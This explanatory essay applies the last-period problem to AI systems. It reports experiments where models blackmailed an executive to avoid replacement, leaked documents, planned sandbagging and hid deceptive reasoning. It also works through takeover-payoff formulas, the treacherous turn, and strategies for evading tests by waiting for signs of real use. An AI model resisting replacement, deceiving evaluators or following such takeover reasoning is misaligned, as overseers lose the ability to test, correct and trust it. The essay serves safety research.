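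The model could send emails without anyone's approval, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. When the model's goal in the story also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

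The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. Some models still blackmailed the executive when the new model would pursue the same goal as the old one. In another story, some leaked confidential documents because of a conflict over goals, although nobody planned to replace them. Models rarely acted harmfully when neither pressure was present. So the threat of replacement seems to matter on its own, but a conflict over goals can also lead a model to act against the firm it works for.

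This isn't quite a last-period problem, because these models could still prevent their replacement and broke the rules to do so. The closest of the human cases is the chief executive who fights a takeover to keep the job. A stricter test would be to tell the model that it would be replaced whatever it did, and then see whether it did its remaining work less carefully or broke a rule for some small gain.

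Many critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged much of this. The story placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together and left the model few other ways to achieve its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A high rate of blackmail in this story is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

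Contrived scenarios can also make models look better than they are, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. The model sorted the runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result does not support the idea that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake.

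Anthropic has reported that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards used blackmail in this test. That is a real improvement in the behaviour measured, but the scenario is now famous, which makes it easier for newer models to recognise. The result would be more reassuring if the same models also behaved well in unfamiliar scenarios that they took to be real.

### What small stakes leave open

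Under the honesty condition, a model with no future to protect behaves well only if H, the strength of whatever else restrains it, is at least G, the gain from cheating. Defecting against a cooperating partner in the last round gains two points in the standard prisoner's dilemma and four in the harshest version that Affonso used. If Claude cooperates there because of a settled disposition, then its H is worth more than a few points in a game, but this doesn't show that H would also outweigh a gain a million times larger.

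Raising the numbers in the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because a million points are worth no more to the model than two. Replacement scenarios describe much larger stakes. In a more extreme version of the Anthropic test, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of the models did so at least some of the time. But the executive was made up, and a model could have treated the scenario as fiction.

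Researchers can't ethically make such stakes real, and a model that learned it was safe to misbehave might do something it had never done in a test. But a model that defects for two imaginary points might refuse to harm an actual customer, just as a person who bluffs at cards may be scrupulous at work. This uncertainty matters most for irreversible actions, where a mistaken prediction can't be corrected after the first failure.

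### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so replacing a model would not mean deleting it. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about later models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial of the procedure, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement.

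Anthropic gave several reasons for making model retirement less final. Some models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement, and the change might reduce that risk. Some users are attached to a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Anthropic also thought it possible, though very uncertain, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

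The promise covers every released model, including those that behaved badly, so unlike deferred pay, it gives a model no extra reason to work well in its last weeks. But it may leave the model with less to gain from resisting replacement, for example by blackmailing someone.

Even that depends on whether the model has learned of the promise and acts differently because of it. A stored model isn't running, so a model that acts to keep pursuing a goal gains little from being stored while its replacement pursues a different one. Researchers could measure the promise's effect by adding it to half of the replacement scenarios and comparing how often the models use blackmail in each half.

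## An AI system with one decisive, unrepeated action

Some researchers worry about a future AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take lasting control if it tried. Once it had done so, nobody could switch it off, punish it or warn the next client, so it is not obvious what would hold it back. In other last-period cases, people can usually respond to the harm. If a model does harm in its last week before retirement, the company that ran it can repair the damage and train the next model differently. A mayor may steal in a final term, but the town still has courts and holds another election.

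Unlike a retiring adviser, this system might have a very long future, but after taking control it would no longer need anyone's good opinion. Under the honesty condition, it therefore holds back only if H (whatever restrains it besides reputation) is at least as large as G (here, the gain from taking control).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described the problem in full in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and called it the treacherous turn. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, paraphrase his example of a machine that makes paperclips. The machine learns that its operators would switch it off if it did anything unusual, so it obeys them until they can no longer stop it, then starts turning everything it can reach, including people, into material for paperclips. Its earlier obedience is like the conduct of an online drug market operator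 who runs an honest business until he disappears with the customers' money.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists what a system needs to behave this way, namely undesirable objectives, the ability to reason strategically, and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. The system doesn't have to be conscious or have desires in the human sense. Volkswagen's diesel cars had no motives, but their software recognised emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions, so the test results were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

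### What a clean record can show

Suppose that an operator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system's good conduct is only strategic and a 90 percent chance that it is sincere. The system then completes 10,000 interactions without doing anything wrong. How much this should reassure the operator depends on how often a strategic system would have slipped up by then. If it would slip with probability s in each interaction, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is strategic as

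0.1 × (1 − s)^10,000 ÷ [0.1 × (1 − s)^10,000 + 0.9].

| How often a strategic system slips | Chance that the system is strategic after 10,000 clean interactions |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 10% |
| Once in 100,000 interactions | 9.1% |
| Once in 10,000 interactions | 3.9% |
| Once in 1,000 interactions | 0.0005% |

If strategic systems slip once in 1,000 interactions, the clean record reduces the risk to about 5 in a million. But if they behave exactly like sincere systems until the decisive moment, the operator learns nothing from the record, however long it is.

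The operator won't know which row of the table applies. Suppose the operator is 90 percent sure that a strategic system would slip once in 1,000 interactions, and gives a 10 percent chance that it would never slip. The overall risk then stays at about 1.1 percent even after a million clean interactions, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a strategic system that never slips.

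Kovařík and colleagues do a similar calculation for an AI system that writes code. The company starts with even odds that the system is misaligned, meaning it would deliberately put security flaws into its code. If a misaligned system did this 1 percent of the time, passing 1,000 tests would reduce the odds to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned system could recognise the tests and behaved well only during them, the odds would still be even.

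Testing can also change which strategic systems remain. If 90 of 100 candidate systems are sincere, five are strategic and careless, and five are strategic and careful, a developer who discards every system that slips will remove the careless ones. The share of strategic systems then falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, but all the remaining strategic systems are careful. The same selection effect made the advisers in the earlier example hard to judge.

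A related risk is that retraining a system that misbehaves may make its record look better without improving its conduct. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised one of its models for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the reasoning while continuing the bad behaviour.

### When taking control would pay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a system that cares only about its own reward would gain by taking control. The system earns a reward r in each step that it runs. As long as humans are in charge, there is a probability p in each step that they shut it down for good. Taking control costs C and uses up one step, but after that nobody can shut the system down. If δ is the discount factor, the two choices are worth

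complying: r ÷ [1 − δ(1 − p)]

taking control: δr ÷ (1 − δ) − C.

With a shutdown chance of 1 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, complying is worth 50.25r and taking control is worth 99r − C, where r is the reward per step and C is the reward lost in taking control. The system gains by taking control unless C is more than about 49r. If the discount factor is 0.9 instead, complying is worth 9.17r and taking control is worth 9r − C, so the system does better to comply even if C is zero.

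Patience makes the adviser more honest, but it gives the AI system more reason to take control, because the system would then keep its future rewards without the risk of losing them. A developer might respond by training systems to disregard the distant future, but Saklakov points out that such systems might be ineffective at long-term tasks.

Even that protection is fragile, because it depends on the model's assumption that control brings the system nothing except safety from shutdown. Bostrom's machine also gets far more material for paperclips. If control raised the reward per step by just 2 percent, a free takeover would be the better choice even at a discount factor of 0.9.

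Saklakov also assumes that an attempt always succeeds. The last column of this table instead shows how likely success would have to be for an attempt to break even, if the attempt uses no resources and failure leaves the system with nothing.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Value of a certain, free takeover | Break-even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
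| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17r | 9r | Not worth it even if certain |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r | 58% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.17r | 99r | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 90.99r | 999r | 9% |

In the main example, a system would need a slightly better than even chance of success before an attempt made sense, which would be hard to achieve against the combined resistance of the world's governments. But the required chance is much lower if the system is more patient or expects humans to shut it down soon. Threatening to shut systems down more readily can therefore make an attempt more attractive, unless the threat also makes success less likely.

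Because success is certain in Saklakov's model and the cost never changes, the system has no reason to wait, so it either takes control immediately or never does. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made success more likely or reduced the cost, and in that case the model can produce a treacherous turn. Suppose that in the main example, with no cost of attempting, the chance of success is 55 percent today and 90 percent in ten steps. An attempt today is worth about 54r, which is more than the 50r from complying forever. But complying for ten steps and then attempting is worth about 82r, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. The system therefore does best by waiting, and for those ten steps it behaves exactly like one that will never try.

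The chance of shutdown in the model also doesn't depend on how the system behaves. In reality, operators would presumably be less likely to shut down a system they trusted, which would give it something like a reputation rent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the system does better by complying than by attempting even a takeover that is certain to succeed and has no drawbacks, if the chance of shutdown is below about 1 in 10,000 per step. But to make the chance that low, operators would have to almost give up the option of shutting the system down, which they would need if their trust turned out to be misplaced.

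Saklakov then models the situation as a game between the system and the humans. If the system loses nothing by taking control, there is no stable peaceful outcome, because humans who understand its incentives will shut it down first. This result requires both sides to know each other's incentives. The humans in the earlier calculation didn't know whether their system was sincere or strategic, and its clean record may not have helped them find out. They might shut down a harmless system or trust a dangerous one.

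He also argues that almost any system would have an incentive to take control unless its goals specifically discouraged it. The argument relies on earlier theorems about goals chosen at random, but developers don't choose goals at random, and his own formulas provide exceptions, such as the impatient system in the first row of the table. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting what a trained system will do. In the model, C is enormous for a well-aligned system because taking control goes against what the system values. C then plays the same role as H in the honesty condition, and the model doesn't show whether training will make C large enough.

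### The dispute over the first critical try

The first critical try is the first time an AI system's failure could not be corrected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in 2022 that most of the danger comes from having to get this try right. People can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to learn from it.

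When Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2026, he compared the problem to launching a space probe. NASA had experience with earlier probes and could test the Mars Observer on the ground, but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely cause was a slow leak that let fuel and oxidiser mix during the 11-month flight. Tests on Earth had not fully reproduced the conditions of that flight. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between a weak AI system and one that could defeat humanity is much greater than the difference between a test chamber and space.

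Another of his comparisons is closer to the last-period problem. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, because a person who plans to steal the billion has good reason to repay the ten. With the numbers from the adviser example, an adviser with ten periods left is honest when cheating would gain 40 but cheats when it would gain 60. Clients who had tested the adviser only with the smaller amount would have seen no cheating.

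Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky has since said that he never meant that people could learn nothing, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. They still disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

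The record calculation suggests that another thousand clean interactions would add little if a strategic system would also have completed them without a slip. A test that such a system couldn't recognise as a test would be far more useful, as would a method of looking inside a system to find out why it behaves well. Researchers might also catch a weaker system trying to take control and study what led to the attempt. Yudkowsky replies that some problems may appear only in systems already too capable to experiment on safely. Neither side can currently measure how common such problems will be, so the dispute is hard to settle.

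The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Drinking from a bottle of water could be fatal if the water were poisoned, but the chance of that is tiny. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising many of the steps in less dangerous conditions. So the size of the risk matters at least as much as having only one try.

The first critical try may not be the last, because developers may go on to build more powerful systems. If each of 50 such systems carried an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 percent. A first success would be more reassuring if the method behind it also worked for later systems.

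### Preventing a decisive advantage

Carlsmith also questions whether any single system has to reach such a position. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | What would be enough for AI systems to take control | How people might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One system tries, without help from other AI systems | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system |
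| Coordination | Several systems agree to try together | Rely less on AI systems to guard each other, and make it hard for them to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Harder, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Notice and correct each case before there are too many |

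He thinks people should try to prevent any system from ever having a unilateral advantage. Spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology could help. Everyone's safety depends on the motives of a system that has such an advantage, but if the system needs others to cooperate, they can refuse, resist or report it.

Stronger defences would also restore some of the conditions under which reputation works. In Saklakov's main example, if they reduced the chance of success to 30 percent, an attempt would be worth about 30r and complying 50r. The system would then be more like an ordinary expert, who can do serious harm but still has a future in which others can respond to it.

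People may need other AI systems to keep a powerful one in check, because a human guard may not be able to follow what a very capable system is doing, and defending against an AI hacker may require an AI defender. The guards could then have a decisive advantage together even if none has one alone. The nine partners in the earlier example had good reason to check the retiring partner's work only because they would lose from a scandal, and guards that would share the benefits of a takeover don't have that reason.

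Systems might also act at the same time without coordinating. A war or natural disaster could weaken human defences and improve the odds for many systems at once. One system's attempt could prompt others to join in because they expected it to succeed, or expected tighter controls if it failed. Ensuring that no system could gain by acting alone is a sensible first aim, but it removes only the simplest way reputation could fail to restrain them.

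### Dispositions that come from training

Saklakov's system calculates whether to take control, much as the adviser calculates whether to cheat. A trained system may not work that way. Developers use rewards to shape a system's behaviour, but the system might learn a settled disposition to accept human control rather than the aim of maximising reward. That disposition would remain when good behaviour no longer benefited the system. Evidence from the final rounds of games suggests that some models keep cooperating when they could gain by defecting, though the stakes in those games were tiny.

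The operator's problem in studying a clean record also arises in training. If sincere and strategic systems behave alike during training, they earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone don't favour either one. Training might still favour sincerity if strategic behaviour is harder to learn or leads to occasional mistakes, but how strongly is an empirical question.

The test team for TrojAI, an American government programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, trained simple agents by trial and error in environments where a signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer. The rewards favoured behaving well at first and betraying the observer later. Reese and colleagues report that no such treacherous turn arose naturally in any of the environments they explored.

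This is mildly reassuring, because rewarding treachery was not enough to produce it. But an agent that learns by trial and error must find the profitable sequence by chance before it can learn to repeat it, and these agents may never have found it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on many descriptions of deception and can reason about a plan before trying it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the systems that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

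Selection can also produce similar behaviour in something that doesn't reason. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast copying, so they checked the organisms' copying rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly except during those episodes.

The TrojAI team also found it easy to implant a treacherous turn on purpose, either by tampering with the training data or by having the agent imitate examples. In related work, the team trained agents to move through a grid to a goal while avoiding squares of lava. When five lava squares formed a cross in an agent's view, the team reversed the rewards, so the agent learned to head for the lava. Such an agent could get through thousands of ordinary grids without a mistake, and no one could tell from that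 record what it would do when it saw a cross.

In principle, an operator could inspect the system itself instead of relying on its record. The TrojAI researchers developed two main ways to look for implanted behaviour, which were to search the numbers inside a model for unusual patterns or to work backwards to find an input that would trigger the behaviour. The second method was arguably more successful in the programme's later rounds, but large language models accept so many possible inputs that the search becomes impractical. Even after finding a hidden behaviour, the researchers could not be sure of removing it completely. Inspection may eventually provide the evidence that a clean record can't, but it isn't yet reliable enough for a system that could take control.

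### Copies and successors

Unlike a human expert, an AI system may have thousands of copies running at once, and if one misbehaves, the developer may shut them all down. A copy that is about to finish its work could therefore have a reason to behave well to protect the others, as members of an organisation may protect it for the next generation. The copy would have this reason only if its goals gave weight to what the others achieve.

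Even then, a shared stake may not deter an attempt to take control, though it makes a copy more careful about small offences that would benefit only itself. Suppose 1,000 copies each face the choice in Saklakov's main example and care about their combined reward. If one copy's failed attempt gets them all shut down, the group loses 50,250r. But a successful attempt would protect every copy and bring the group 99,000r. Both amounts are 1,000 times those for a single copy, so the break-even chance of success is still 51 percent.

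Copies could also make an attempt more dangerous because, having had the same training, they may respond to the same opportunity in the same way without communicating. An operator who uses copies to guard one another may therefore have less protection than they would expect from the number of guards. Guards from different developers, trained in different ways, would be less likely to make the same choice at the same moment.

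The prospect of a successor can make an AI system more or less likely to attempt a decisive action now. If the system expects its successor to pursue the same goals with greater ability, it has less reason to take the risk itself, because the successor will have a better chance of success. This makes the present system safer only by moving the danger to the next one. If it expects a successor with different goals, it lacks that reason to wait and may try to act before it is replaced. A human partner nearing retirement usually wants the firm to continue. Whether an AI system would want similar continuity depends on its goals, which its operators may not know.

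### Hiding the real moment among simulations

An AI system's operators can simulate an action many times, even if it can happen only once in reality. Someone planning a theft knows that the money in front of them is real, but an AI system may not be able to tell whether an apparent chance to take control is real or part of a test. That uncertainty could restrain the system much as having a long career ahead restrains an adviser.

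Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, prove a precise version of this idea for two AI programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma. They first consider programs that watch one simulation of their game before they play. These programs still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are in the real game. The simulated programs can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating either.

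The solution is to let the simulated programs watch simulations too:

1. Before the two programs choose, a device tries to simulate their whole situation, including the device itself.
2. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device refuses to run another simulation. This stops the chain from going on forever.
3. The pair in the deepest simulation chooses first. The pair one level up sees that result and then chooses, and so on up to the real pair.
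4. Only the real pair's choices count towards the payoffs, but a program can't tell whether it belongs to the real pair.

A program about to choose therefore assigns a 99 percent probability to being in a simulation. This example uses the standard payoffs from the earlier games and assumes that both programs play grim trigger, so they cooperate unless they have seen a defection. If a program defects now, there is a 1 percent chance that the game is real and it gains 5, and a 99 percent chance that the pairs above will see the defection and copy it, which leads to a real payoff of 1. Defecting is worth 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

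The researchers prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a known end. The probability of another simulation takes the place of the discount factor. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if that probability is at least 50 percent, the same threshold as in the repeated game. As in repeated games, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because both programs may always defect, or one may threaten to defect to force an unfair deal on the other.

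The last-period problem returns if the number of simulations is limited. If the device can never run more than three, a program that has seen three can infer that it is in the real game, so it has no reason to cooperate. A program that has seen two can predict this, and cooperation unravels as it did for the adviser with a known retirement date.

The proof concerns two programs that both take part in the simulation, whereas the danger here involves humans, whom nobody can simulate in this way. But operators can make a system unsure whether it is being tested by using tests that look exactly like real use. In Kovařík and colleagues' coding example, the system faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. It can't tell tests from real tasks or remember earlier ones, so it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. If it gains only from flaws in real code, its best strategy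 is to insert a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing the tests and, if it does, inserts about ten flaws in the real tasks.

The same method gives a more encouraging answer for an unrepeated action. If the system faces exactly one real opportunity to take control after 1,000 tests that it can't distinguish from the real one, its best strategy is to attempt a takeover with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 each time. Its probability of passing every test and then seizing the real opportunity is about 1 in 2,700.

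But if each of the 10,000 real tasks offers a chance to take control, and a single attempt is certain to succeed, the system can misbehave much less often and still be likely to take control. If it misbehaved about once in 4,200 tasks, it would have about a 72 percent chance of passing the tests and later taking control. Simulation therefore works well only if the tests greatly outnumber the real opportunities, which is another reason to prevent a system from holding a decisive advantage for long.

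### When a system can tell the difference

These results depend on the system being unable to recognise a test, so evaluation awareness weakens them. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that usually can't tell whether it is being tested, but sometimes notices something that could appear only in real use. Its best strategy may be to behave perfectly until it sees such a sign and then take the decisive action. With this strategy it will pass any number of tests, because the sign never appears in them.

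A little information about whether an opportunity is real or a test can greatly increase a system's chance of taking control. If the single real opportunity has a 1 percent chance of containing a sign that it is real, a system that waits for that sign has a 1 percent chance of taking control, compared with 1 in 2,700 when it can't tell at all. Running a million tests would lower the second figure but not the first.

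If the system can sometimes recognise tests but not real use, the operators regain some of the advantage. When the system sees no sign of a test, the situation is more likely to be real, so its best strategy may be to act then. But some tests will also contain no sign, so it may misbehave in one of them and reveal itself. Operators should therefore worry more about clues that reveal real use than about occasional clues that reveal a test.

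Language models have already shown some ability to recognize when they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which, according to the developer's documents, a high score in biology would prevent Claude 3.7 from being released. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation seemed to be a test of its ethics and answered correctly. This reasoning makes its correct answers much weaker evidence of honesty.

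Anthropic's blackmail experiment raised a similar concern, because Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far more often in the runs it judged real. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues called models' scores on situational awareness tests not particularly impressive, but expected steady improvement. Since models train on much of the internet, they may also learn to recognise published tests.

Some philosophers would object that no simulation could be indistinguishable from reality, for example because a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI system receives its information as a stream of data, which a simulation could in principle also supply. They take the practical difficulty of building such a simulation more seriously. Testers can easily make a test look like the real case to a program that just reads a list of numbers and decides how much to donate to charity. If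 the program can log in to its owner's bank account, they have to build a convincing copy of the bank.

A system with a real chance of taking control would probably have access to much more than a bank account. Testers would have to simulate everything it could check, including other people's reactions and events that unfold over months, and a more capable system would be better at finding mistakes in the simulation. But better AI tools could also help testers build more realistic simulations, and Kovařík and colleagues think nobody yet knows whether the testers or the systems being tested will gain more.

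Operators can also make real use more like the tests. A system that receives only short documents in a standard format has fewer ways to tell whether it is being tested than one that can browse the internet. Kovarik and colleagues suggest looking for a system advanced enough to do a particular job but simple enough to test in a simulation it can't distinguish from real use. Such a system might check contracts or search for errors in code. A company that wanted one system to run its whole business would lose this protection, because the access that makes the system useful would also help it recognise when its actions were real.
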